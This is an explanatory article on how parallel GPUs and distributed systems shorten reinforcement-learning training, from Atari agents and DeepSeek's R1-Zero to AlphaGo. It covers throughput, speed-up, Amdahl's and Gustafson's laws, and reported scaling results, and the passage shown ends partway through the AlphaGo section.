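# How parallel GPUs shorten reinforcement-learning training, and what limits the speed-up

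## The training loop and how speed-up is measured

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system attempts a task, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board and video games, robot controllers and, more recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers in advance and the system learns to reproduce them. A reinforcement learner has to generate its own training material, which takes computing time before any learning happens.

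Most of this computing runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Developers can shorten training by spreading the work over many GPUs. The reported speed-up depends on which parts of the work can run at the same time and on how "faster" is defined, since researchers use the word for several different measurements.

### The loop

The policy is the model being trained, a neural network that takes in a situation and chooses an action. Its behavior depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training is a loop. The policy produces a set of rollouts, which are recorded attempts at the task, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. A learning algorithm then uses the scored rollouts to adjust the weights. This step is called an update, and the updated policy produces the next set of rollouts.

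For example, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) used *Cleanba*, a software platform for this kind of training, to train policies on 57 Atari video games. The policy receives the last four screens in greyscale and picks a joystick action, and the game returns the next screen and any points. Processes called actors play the game, and a process called the learner updates the policy. In a typical setup with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm), eight copies of the game run for 128 steps each, which yields 1,024 steps of play. A game can last far longer than 128 steps, so the actors send the learner stretches of play instead of finished games. The learner splits the 1,024 steps into four portions and goes through all of them four times, updating the policy after each portion, which makes 16 updates before play resumes.

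For a language model, an action is a token (a word or part of one), and a rollout is a complete answer to a prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the model R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating human-written solutions. The prompts were problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and simple rules checked the results, for instance by comparing a final number with the reference answer or by running code against tests. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm now common in this kind of training. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and rates each by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0, each correct answer is rated +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The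 update then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

Each update to R1-Zero used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, one for each of the next 16 updates. The run had 10,400 updates, so it needed 650 rounds of generation. During the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

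### What can run side by side

Within a round, the rollouts are independent. One GPU can work on question 1 while another works on question 32, without communicating until both are done. Lecturers at TU Delft call such work embarrassingly parallel, and it is the only kind that ten processors should be expected to finish ten times sooner than one. Scoring can be divided in much the same way. DeepSeek ran its slow rule-based checks while other answers were still in progress, which avoided most of the delay.

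The steps within a single rollout, however, must run in order. An Atari policy cannot choose its next move until it has the screen that its last move produced. A language model cannot compute token 501 before token 500 exists, since each token is part of the input for the next. Several GPUs can share the arithmetic for one token, but they can't work on different parts of the answer at the same time. At an assumed rate of 100 tokens a second, an answer of 32,768 tokens (R1-Zero's limit for most of the run) takes about five and a half minutes, even if other GPUs are idle. DeepSeek partly got around this by using a component of the model to guess tokens ahead and having the model check the guesses, which reduces the number of sequential steps but doesn't eliminate them.

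Updates must also happen in sequence, because the learning algorithm computes each change from the current weights, which depend on the previous update. In the strictest version of the loop, which Huang and colleagues call synchronous, the actors play and the learner updates in turn, each idle while the other works. Developers can run both at once if they accept rollouts from a slightly older policy (staleness), which can reduce the quality of learning.

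So there is a great deal of parallel work in each turn of the loop, and the turns themselves come one after another.

### What a GPU does well, and data parallelism

A GPU is most efficient when it applies the same numbers to a lot of data at once, so generating a single long answer uses it poorly. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) traces the problem to memory. The chip has to fetch the model's weights for every new token, and it does little arithmetic per fetch when few answers are in progress. If it advances many answers together, one fetch serves them all. In one experiment on fixed hardware, generating four times as many answers per round increased the collection time only from 39 to 68 seconds, which raised throughput (experience generated and consumed per unit of time) by a factor of 2.29.

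The update doesn't have this problem, because the answers already exist and the GPU can process thousands of token positions at once, in the large matrix multiplications that suit it. But this work keeps the GPU almost fully busy. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch in a GRPO run, the update itself took about twice as long, 209 seconds instead of 101. Making the update faster therefore requires more GPUs.

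The usual way to use several GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a full copy of the policy, takes its own share of the batch and computes a gradient, which is a list of how much each weight should change and in which direction. The GPUs average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. In an Atari example from Huang and colleagues, one GPU running 120 games for 128 steps collects a batch of 15,360 steps. Two GPUs running 60 games each collect 7,680 steps apiece, so the averaged gradient still draws on 15,360 steps, and the learning algorithm's settings do not change. A policy as big as R1-Zero, with 671 billion weights, does not fit in one GPU's memory, so each copy is spread across a group of GPUs. In both cases, the copies have to exchange gradients at every update, which takes time.

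### Two formulas for training time

The total time on the clock is easy to write down in terms of updates:

training time = number of updates × time per update

R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 data-center GPUs. Its 10,400 updates took an average of about 69 seconds each, including generation, scoring and everything else. Later updates probably took longer than earlier ones, because the model's answers grew much longer during training.

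One can also count experience:

time-to-target = samples-to-target ÷ throughput

Here samples-to-target is the number of rollouts the policy needs to reach a fixed level of performance. R1-Zero's training used 10,400 × 512, or about 5.3 million, answers at roughly 27,000 an hour, which gives the same 198 hours. The formulas must agree because the number of samples is the number of updates times the batch size. Counting updates shows how many steps must run in sequence regardless of the hardware, while counting samples helps readers avoid an easy mistake in interpreting claims about speed.

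Higher throughput does not always shorten training, because a change that raises throughput can also raise samples-to-target. Engineers tend to publish throughput because they can measure it in minutes. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a target of 77% accuracy. The reference run used 1,024 answers per update and took 11.9 hours. They then doubled the batch and left the learning rate (the size of the step taken at each update) unchanged. Throughput rose by 17%, but the run needed 67% more answers to reach the target, so it took 16.9 hours, about 1.42 times as long (1.67 ÷ 1.17). It made 100 updates at ten minutes each, compared with 120 at six minutes each in the reference run. With a suitably larger learning rate, the doubled batch took only 9.5 hours. These times are a little coarse, since the team tested the model only at intervals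 and counted the last run as reaching the target at 76.7%, but the gap between 9.5 and 16.9 hours on the same hardware is too large for that to explain.

Huang and colleagues found a more drastic case with moolib, another program for Atari training. They followed its recommended settings for eight GPUs, which raised the number of simultaneous games from 256 to 2,048. Training on 200 million frames took about 27 minutes, but the median score was 28.5% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. With 256 games, moolib reached about 140% on the same number of frames. The team suspected that the increase in games had caused the low score and went back to 256, but did not isolate the cause further.

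### Speed-up, efficiency and strong scaling

Speed-up is the old time divided by the new time. Parallel efficiency is the speed-up divided by the factor by which the hardware grew, so 100% means that every added GPU contributed as much as the ones before it. Li and colleagues cite a well-known example from outside reinforcement learning, in which Goyal and colleagues cut an image-recognition training run from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to 1 hour on 256, at equal accuracy. The speed-up is 29 and the hardware grew 32-fold, so the efficiency is about 91%. This is strong scaling, which measures how much sooner a fixed job finishes on more hardware. The result is more useful than most of the figures in this field because it measures the time to a finished result.

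Many published efficiency figures measure only throughput. *HybridFlow* (2024), which describes a system for training language models on human feedback, reports a strong-scaling efficiency of 66.8% up to 128 GPUs, calculated as the growth in throughput divided by the growth in GPUs. For a model that starts on 8 GPUs, that would mean 10.7 times the throughput from 16 times as many GPUs. Part of the loss occurs because the batch stayed the same size, so each GPU's share became too small to use it fully.

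Huang and colleagues report a higher figure, 93%, for Atari training on 16 to 128 GPUs. But they doubled the number of games and the batch size each time they doubled the GPUs, so every GPU stayed as busy as before. This is called weak scaling, where the work grows with the hardware. At 128 GPUs the system played over 400,000 steps of Breakout a second, but the team still observed "limited benefits" because the system learned less from each step with larger batches, especially early in training. They ran each setting only once. Comparing 93% with 66.8% does not show which system scales better.

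Efficiency can exceed 100%. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023), which covers an earlier system for language models, describes better-than-proportional gains on small numbers of GPUs. Spreading a model over more GPUs frees memory on each one, which leaves room for a bigger batch that the GPU can process more efficiently. The effect faded as the number of GPUs rose to 64, where the gains were proportional or less.

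Papers on training software often use "speed-up" to mean a gain over rival software on the same number of GPUs. *HybridFlow* reports a speed-up of 1.53 to 1.71 times over its best competitor with a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, which does not measure how much each added GPU contributed. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists gains for four such systems, from 1.59 times on average for one to as much as 20.57 times for another, and warns that the baselines, cluster sizes and chips all differ.

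### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The classic argument about the limits of parallel hardware is much older than GPUs. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs were "housekeeping", which had to run in sequence. Even if engineers halved that share or did slightly better, he argued, parallel processors could never deliver more than five to seven times the speed of a sequential machine. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

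speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

where N is the number of processors and s is the serial share, the fraction of the one-processor running time that cannot be divided. The other part of the work shrinks as N grows and s does not, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ s. Take a job that needs 100 hours on one GPU, with 5% of the work serial:

| GPUs | Hours | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency | GPU-hours used |
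|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 69% | 145 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 17% | 595 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 | 2% | 5,095 |

The ceiling is 20. Going from 100 GPUs to 1,000 saves 51 minutes and costs 4,500 GPU-hours.

Even a small share of serial work can limit the speed-up. With 8 GPUs as the starting machine, Amdahl's formula gives a serial share of 3.3% for the 66.8% scaling efficiency in *HybridFlow*, which would cap throughput at about 30 times its starting value. This is only an illustration, because part of the real loss comes from underfilled GPUs rather than a fixed block of serial work.

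Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, accepted Amdahl's formula but objected to how people used it. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three physics programs whose serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up of such programs to 250 at most, but the group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 by giving the machine bigger problems. Gustafson argued that people with a bigger machine really do run finer simulations in the same tolerable running time. The parallel part of the work then grows with the number of processors, while the serial part hardly grows. If s is now the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the scaled speed-up for N processors is N + (1 − N) × s, which is about 950 for 1,000 processors and a serial share of 5%.

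In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, Shi (1996) argued that the two laws are identical and the dispute between them a misunderstanding. The speed-ups of 950 and 19.6 are compatible because the serial percentages behind them refer to different jobs. Gustafson's enlarged job would take a single processor 950 times as long as the parallel machine, so the same serial work makes up only about 0.005% of the single-processor time. Putting 0.005% into Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of 950. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a 1988 NASA report, cautions that in many scientific problems the work grows faster than the size of the problem, so doing a thousand times the work allows a problem well under a thousand times as large.

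Both readings apply to reinforcement learning. A laboratory with a fixed number of weeks and many new GPUs can train a larger policy, allow longer answers, or collect more of them per update, and Gustafson's arithmetic describes its position fairly well. Someone who asks how soon a policy will reach a given level of skill has fixed the job, so Amdahl's arithmetic applies. His limit is less strict here, though, because the number of updates isn't fixed as his housekeeping was. Goyal and colleagues got their 29-fold speed-up by making each batch 32 times larger and taking 32 times fewer updates. This exchange works up to a critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few updates.

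## Gathering experience on many machines at once

Rollouts are independent, so the most direct way to gather experience faster is to run more of them at the same time. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind and Google built several systems that did this, mostly for video games. The systems differ in which machines run the policy, which compute the updates, and what data the machines must send each other over the network.

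### Gorila

In 2015 the best-known program for Atari games was DQN (deep Q-network). Its neural network estimates how many points each joystick move will eventually bring, and the program usually makes the move with the highest estimate. DQN also stores past play in a replay memory and draws random samples from it for each update, so it can learn from moves that an older version of the network chose. On one GPU, training on a single game took 12 to 14 days.

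Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided this work among about 130 machines. Their system, Gorila (General Reinforcement Learning Architecture), had 100 pairs of actors and learners. Each pair had its own copy of the game and its own replay memory, so recorded play never crossed the network. The learner computed a gradient from a sample of the recorded play and sent it to a parameter server, a group of 31 machines that held the master copy of the weights. The server applied gradients without waiting for every learner to send one, and the actors and learners fetched the current weights before every move.

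Gorila freed both play and learning from the limits of a single machine, but by the time a gradient reached the server, other learners had often changed the weights used to compute it. The server therefore discarded gradients older than a set limit, and the learners discarded those from samples with unusually large errors.

Gorila passed the single-GPU program's best score on 19 of 49 games within 6 hours, on 30 within 24 hours and on 38 within 36 hours. Nair and colleagues call this roughly a tenfold reduction in training time, which is modest for 100 actors and 100 learners. The true factor is hard to determine, since the single-GPU program may have reached its best score well before the end of its two weeks of training. Gorila beat the single-GPU program on 41 games when play began from positions taken from human games, but on only 31 under DQN's original test.

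### A3C

A year later, DeepMind researchers ran 16 parallel workers on the CPU cores of one machine, so gradients and weights no longer had to travel between machines (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Each worker played its own copy of the game for a few steps, computed a gradient and applied it to a set of weights in shared memory, without waiting for the others.

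The design also has no replay memory. DQN needed one because consecutive game screens look alike, and a network that learns from a run of similar screens becomes unstable. Here, sixteen workers at different points in the game provide varied screens instead. The best algorithm of this kind was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy together with an estimate of future points and reinforces moves that turn out better than the estimate.

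The team calculated speed-ups from the time each method took to reach a fixed score on seven games. With 16 workers, A3C was 12.5 times as fast as with one, a parallel efficiency of 78%. A simpler method, one-step Q-learning, was 24.1 times as fast, an efficiency of 151%. Its efficiency exceeded 100% because it often needed less experience to reach a given score when more workers took part.

After four days on 16 CPU cores, A3C had a median score of 117% of human level over 57 games. The A3C paper lists 71% for Gorila after four days on 100 machines, and 48% for DQN after eight days on a GPU. Part of this gap comes from A3C's better learning algorithm rather than from parallelism.

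A3C made poor use of GPUs because each worker needs a decision about one screen at a time. Babaeizadeh (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU*, described a hybrid version that batches the workers' requests for a GPU. *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed a framework that could learn from hundreds of actors on one machine. In the framework's simplest form, all the games advance together one step at a time, so every step takes as long as the slowest game. This delay matters little for Atari, where steps are quick, but more in 3D games that are slow to draw and restart.

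### IMPALA

In *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), actors send their experience to a central learner, whereas workers in distributed versions of A3C send gradients to a central server. Each actor fetches the latest weights, plays a fixed number of steps, and puts the record in a queue, including the screens, moves, rewards and the probability it gave to each move. The learner takes batches of these records from the queue and computes the updates on a GPU, without either side waiting for the other.

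In IMPALA, the learner receives whole stretches of play from many actors and can process most of the steps in them together, which makes the GPU much more useful. The learner computes each gradient from its own current weights, so the gradients are no longer outdated. The experience can still be a few updates old, and IMPALA corrects for this with a method called V-trace.

IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D mazes and games, with 500 CPUs and one Nvidia P100 GPU. Distributed A3C processed 46,000 to 50,000 with 200 CPUs. On a single machine with 48 CPUs and a GPU, IMPALA processed 24,000 frames a second on a task with slow restarts, while a system that advanced all its games in step processed 5,500.

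On a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, IMPALA with one learner took about 10 hours to match the performance that A3C approached after 7.5 days. It was 18 times faster with fewer machines collecting experience (150 actors against A3C's 210 workers), and some of the gain came from learning more per frame. Espeholt and colleagues then used eight learner GPUs instead of one, which raised throughput from 30,000 to 210,000 frames a second. The policy reached practically the same final score in the same number of steps (49.1% of human level, against 49.4% with one GPU), so training time fell almost sevenfold.

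The eight learners update synchronously. The IMPALA paper calls this vital for limiting the amount of experience needed when training on many machines. Later work from Google describes asynchronous gradients like Gorila's as wasteful of samples and not much faster.

### Ape-X

The same division between actors and a central learner works for DQN. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes Ape-X, a system with 360 actors, each on one CPU core, and a single learner on a P100. Together, the actors add about 12,500 steps a second to one shared replay memory, while the learner can train on about 9,700. At that rate, the actors replace the memory's two million steps in less than three minutes, and the learner never trains on some of them.

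The system deals with this by ranking the experience. Each actor calculates how far the network's estimate was from what happened, and the learner samples the steps with the largest errors most often. The ranking takes little extra computation because the actors already run the network to choose moves. They send their records in compressed batches and fetch new weights about every three seconds. Horgan and colleagues point out that experience goes out of date more slowly than gradients, so communication delays matter less. They say that actors and learners could even run in different data centers.

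Ape-X reached a median of 434% of human level on Atari after five days, while Rainbow, the strongest single-GPU program in the comparison, reached 223% after ten. But Ape-X used 22.8 billion frames per game, 114 times as many as Rainbow. Using that many frames makes sense when simulated play is easy to generate and time is short, but it would be impractical for a robot in a laboratory.

The team also trained with between 8 and 256 actors for 35 hours on six games, keeping the number of updates the same. Scores improved consistently as the number of actors rose. The team then used 32 actors and copied every step into the memory eight times, which refreshed the memory as quickly as 256 actors would. The scores didn't match those from 256 actors, so the extra actors had helped mainly by adding more varied experience.

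### SEED RL

IMPALA's actors run the neural network on CPUs, which are slow at it, especially when the network is large. The actors also have to download the weights repeatedly. *SEED RL* (Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a 30-megabyte network, 100,000 screens a second and stretches of 20 steps. The total traffic is 148 gigabytes a second, of which the screens account for only 2.

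In SEED, the actors have no copy of the policy. An actor sends each new screen to the learner's machine, where an accelerator (a GPU or one of Google's TPU chips) chooses the move and sends it back. The policy's weights stay on the learner's side, which can cut network traffic by as much as 99%. But an actor has to wait for an answer over the network at every step. SEED hides this delay by running 12 to 16 games on each four-CPU actor machine, so that some games can advance while others wait. This also makes better use of the accelerator, which can choose moves for many games in one batch.

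| System, on DeepMind Lab | Accelerator | CPUs for actors | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 1 P100 GPU | 176 | 30,000 |
| SEED | 1 P100 GPU | 44 | 19,000 |
| SEED | 2 TPU v3 cores | 104 | 74,000 |
| SEED | 8 TPU v3 cores | 520 | 330,000 |
| SEED | 64 TPU v3 cores | 4,160 | 2,400,000 |

With eight TPU cores, SEED needed no more experience than IMPALA, so training was 11 times faster. Much of that speed-up came from using more and newer hardware. On the same GPU, SEED was slower than IMPALA, although it used a quarter as many CPUs. The design's clearest benefit is its lower cost, about $25 per billion frames on two TPU cores, compared with $90 for IMPALA. *Massively Scaling Reinforcement Learning with SEED RL* (Espeholt, 2020) estimates that IMPALA would need 14,000 CPUs to match the speed of the largest run.

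That largest run processed frames 80 times as fast as IMPALA, but it used a much larger batch, and its policy needed far more experience to learn the one task on which the team tried it. SEED's advantage can also disappear in small setups. *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* (2020) compared it with a synchronous system on a football game, giving each system 16 copies of the game and one GPU. The synchronous system ran 829 steps a second against SEED's 609, and its policy had the better goal difference after 20 million steps.

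*SRL* (2023) generalizes both layouts. IMPALA puts the game and the policy on the same machine, and SEED puts the policy and the learner together. SRL can place all three separately, each on the hardware it needs. Its developers tested it on hide-and-seek, a simulated world in which OpenAI had trained teams of agents to barricade themselves with boxes. They report reaching the same behavior up to five times faster than OpenAI's system, and they ran a harder version of the game on more than 15,000 CPU cores and 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

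### Eight GPUs in one server

Most researchers don't have thousands of CPUs. In *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke and Abbeel (2018) tested what a single server could do, an Nvidia DGX-1 with eight P100 GPUs and 40 CPU cores. They used data parallelism, and each GPU also chose the moves for its own Atari games. To keep each GPU busy, they split its games into two groups, so it could choose moves for one group while the CPU cores advanced the other.

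With all eight GPUs, PPO mastered Pong in four minutes. On several other games, the policies got through the steep early phase of learning in under ten minutes. The team also measured how many hours runs of 50 million steps took on one to eight GPUs, with five CPU cores per GPU.

| Algorithm | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs | Speed-up on 8 | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (synchronous A3C) | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 6.4 | 81% |
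| Categorical DQN, batch of 2,048 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 74% |
| PPO | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 50% |
| DQN, batch of 512 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Rainbow variant, batch of 512 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 28% |

The same server gave speed-ups from 2.2 to 6.4, depending on the algorithm. The two programs with a batch of 512 scaled worst, probably because each of the eight GPUs had only 64 steps to work on. For the Rainbow variant, going from four GPUs to eight saved 12 minutes out of six and a half hours.

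A2C's 6.4-fold speed-up on eight GPUs, an efficiency of 81%, probably overstates the gain in time-to-target. Each GPU added 16 games, so the batch grew with the hardware, as in the weak-scaling tests of Huang and colleagues. In a separate comparison over 49 games, A2C reached a median of 65% of human level after 25 million steps when it ran 16 games at a time, but 48% when it ran 128, the number that eight GPUs would run.

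Waiting for the other GPUs did not make synchronous training slower than asynchronous training here. On eight GPUs, asynchronous A3C took 0.65 hours, slightly longer than synchronous A2C. On four GPUs, asynchronous DQN took 3.9 hours and synchronous DQN took 3.1.

Adamski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with CPUs alone in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They cut Atari training from 10 hours on 24 cores to 21 minutes on 768, an efficiency of about 89%. Their machines waited for one another at each update, while the processes inside each machine ran asynchronously. They attribute the near-linear scaling up to 64 machines to this arrangement, careful tuning and a batch of up to 2,048.

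### Simulators that run on the GPU

In all of these systems, the game runs on CPUs and the learner on an accelerator, so every screen has to pass from one to the other. Developers can avoid this by rewriting the simulator to run on the GPU. Dalton and colleagues did this for Atari games in 2019, and Nvidia did it for robot simulation with Isaac Gym in 2021.

Isaac Gym stores the joint angles and speeds of thousands of simulated robots in large arrays, and each physics operation advances all the robots at once. The policy reads the arrays directly from the GPU's memory and writes its motor commands back there. The data doesn't need to go through the CPU, and one GPU does work that used to require a cluster.

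Rudin and colleagues used this simulator in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). With one workstation GPU, they trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20. The policy then worked on a real robot. Humanoid robots are harder to control, but *FastTD3*, a method Seo and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on a single A100.

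These times are possible because this kind of physics simulation runs the same short calculation for every robot. A simulator is much harder to run efficiently on a GPU if its copies do very different things at each step or take very different times to finish.

### How many copies are useful

Adding copies of a game means either collecting a larger batch or, to keep the batch the same size, having each copy play fewer steps between updates.

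Stooke and Abbeel tried both larger batches and shorter stretches. With A2C, they kept the stretches at five steps and went from 16 copies to 512, which raised the batch from 80 steps to 2,560. Scores mostly stayed as high, but the policy gradually learned less from each step. With PPO, they kept the batch at 2,048 steps and went from 8 copies running 256 steps each to 512 copies running 4 each. The policies still learned with 512 copies, but the median score over 49 games fell from about 120% of human level with 8 copies to 97% with 128.

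Very short stretches are a problem because many moves are rewarded only later. If a stretch ends before the reward arrives, the algorithm has to rely on its own estimate of future rewards, which is poor early in training. Rudin and colleagues found that their walking robots learned less well when each had less than about half a second of simulated time between updates. Once stretches were that short, adding robots made each round faster but the policy worse, unless the batch grew too.

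Copies of a game can also be too similar. In some of Stooke and Abbeel's experiments, learning failed almost at once because hundreds of games had started from the same position and produced nearly the same experience. They fixed this by playing a random number of random moves in each copy before training began. In DeepMind Lab, bigger batches raised the amount of experience needed. The SEED team suspected a lasting version of the same problem, in which the tasks offered too little variety to fill those batches.

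The point at which extra copies stop helping therefore varies a lot. Ape-X was still improving at 256 actors, each with its own probability of trying random moves. In Stooke and Abbeel's tests, DQN learned about equally well with any number of copies up to about 200. On Atari, SEED reached a median of 1,880% of human level in 1.8 days with 610 copies, compared with five days for the previous best system. With 1,200 copies, a larger batch and a simpler input, throughput rose by 69%, but the median never got much above 1,000%. Because these settings changed together, the number of copies may not be the main cause of the lower score.

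### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies move almost no data between processors, whereas all the methods so far have to move weights, gradients or experience. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2016 that evolutionary methods are easy to divide among machines because each worker only has to test a candidate and report its score.

Every worker begins with the same weights. It adds a small amount of random noise to them, plays a whole rollout with the altered policy and records the total reward. The update moves the weights toward the noise that scored well:

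new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise)

In practice, the scores are first adjusted to average zero. The weights then move toward noise that scored above average and away from noise that scored below it.

Workers only need to send their scores, because they can recreate each other's noise from seeds. A seed is a starting number that determines a computer's entire sequence of random numbers, and every worker knows the seeds of all the others. Once the scores arrive, each worker can compute the same update for itself. For IMPALA's smaller network, which has 1.2 million weights, a worker in an evolution strategy would send one number instead of a gradient of 1.2 million numbers.

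Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on 18 CPU cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440, as reported in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With 80 times as many cores, training reached a fixed level of performance about 66 times faster, which is 82% of a linear speed-up. On Atari, one hour on 720 cores gave results comparable to a day of training with A3C.

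The method uses experience inefficiently because it reduces an entire rollout to a single score, without tracking which moves earned it. On Atari it needed 3 to 10 times as much play as A3C. The difference in computation was smaller, because workers don't compute gradients and so do less work per step. But each update still has to wait for whole rollouts to finish, however many workers there are.

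*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) reports better results than PPO and GRPO from using random noise to search a language model's weights. Qiu and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion weights on an arithmetic puzzle, with only 30 noisy copies per update. Most researchers had assumed for years that random noise could not usefully search billions of weights.

Evolution strategies are difficult to run efficiently on language models. A GPU generates text efficiently when many answers share one set of weights, but an evolution strategy gives every copy of the model different weights. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar and colleagues addressed this by making each copy's noise the product of two thin matrices. The GPU can then process the shared weights once for all the copies and add a small correction for each.

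## AlphaGo and its successors: hardware, training time and measured speed-up

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first win by a computer over a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind and other groups later trained several more Go programs on very different amounts of hardware. One of these, Minigo, became an industry benchmark, so the time it takes to reach the same strength has been measured on both 8 GPUs and 1,792 GPUs.

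More processors let a Go program examine more possible continuations before each move in a game, and play more games against itself at the same time during training. Only the extra self-play shortens training, but news articles often reported the hardware used for playing. AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs to play Fan Hui, and 50 GPUs for its training.

### Parallel search during play

AlphaGo chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. A simulation starts from the current position and follows the moves that look best so far, until it reaches a position the program has not examined. AlphaGo evaluates that position with a neural network called the value network, which estimates who will win, and with a small, fast policy that plays the game out to the end. The program then updates the average result of every move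 along the path, so the next simulation starts with slightly better information. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

As described, this method is sequential because each simulation relies on the averages left by earlier ones. If 40 threads began together, they would all read the same averages, follow the same path and examine the same position. Silver and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, avoided this with virtual loss. When a thread passes through a move, the program records a few imaginary defeats for that move, which lowers its average and leads the other threads to different moves. Once the thread has finished, the program replaces the imaginary defeats with the real result.

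Suppose move A has won 6 of 10 simulations (60%) and move B has won 11 of 20 (55%). The first thread picks A. With three virtual losses, A's record becomes 6 of 13, or 46%, so the second thread picks B. When the first thread finishes its simulation, the program replaces the virtual losses with the real result. If that result is a win, A's record becomes 7 of 11, or 64%. This example leaves out the bonus that the real program gives to moves it has rarely tried.

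Virtual loss spreads the threads across different positions, but a thousand parallel simulations still produce a weaker search than a thousand sequential ones. Each thread selects its path before the other threads' results are available, so some threads explore moves that those results would have ruled out.

### How much strength each doubling of GPUs added

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on different machines with two seconds of thinking time per move. They reported strength as Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% and a 200-point lead means 76%. The last column below gives the Elo gain over the previous row, divided by the number of doublings between the two rows.

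| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating | Gain per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 42 |

The second GPU added far more than any later one, probably because 40 search threads had been waiting for a single GPU to evaluate their positions. Returns then fell quickly on the single machine. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 added almost nothing, but it also meant moving from one machine to many. The 64-GPU version had to send positions over a network and ran 12 search threads, compared with 40 on the single machine. The later rows add threads and CPUs along with GPUs, so their gains do not come from GPUs alone.

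Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added an average of 54 Elo points per doubling. A program would therefore score about 58% against a copy of itself running on half the hardware. That advantage is useful in a match but expensive, and better training improved play far more. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, running on a single machine with four of Google's TPU chips, beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games they played. AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, ran on 48 TPUs.

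### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo was trained in three stages, each on 50 GPUs. In the first, which took about three weeks, a policy learned to predict the moves of strong human players. In the second, reinforcement learning improved this policy through games against earlier versions of itself. This stage took one day, for 10,000 updates of 128 games each. The games needed little computation because the policy chose its moves without search. In the third stage, which took a week, a value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Reinforcement learning therefore took one of the roughly 29 days of training.

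AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play, without human games. It ran a tree search before every move, and its network learned to predict both the move the search rated best and the eventual winner. The network plays better with search than without it, so the games always contain moves somewhat better than it would choose by itself. Learning from these moves improves the network, which in turn improves later searches. However, each rollout (here, one self-play game) takes many thousands of network evaluations.

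Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, state that the first AlphaGo Zero run played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations per move taking roughly 0.4 seconds. If a game lasts 250 moves, it takes 100 seconds, and 4.9 million such games played one after another would take about 15.5 years. To finish them in three days, DeepMind must have run around 1,900 games at once.

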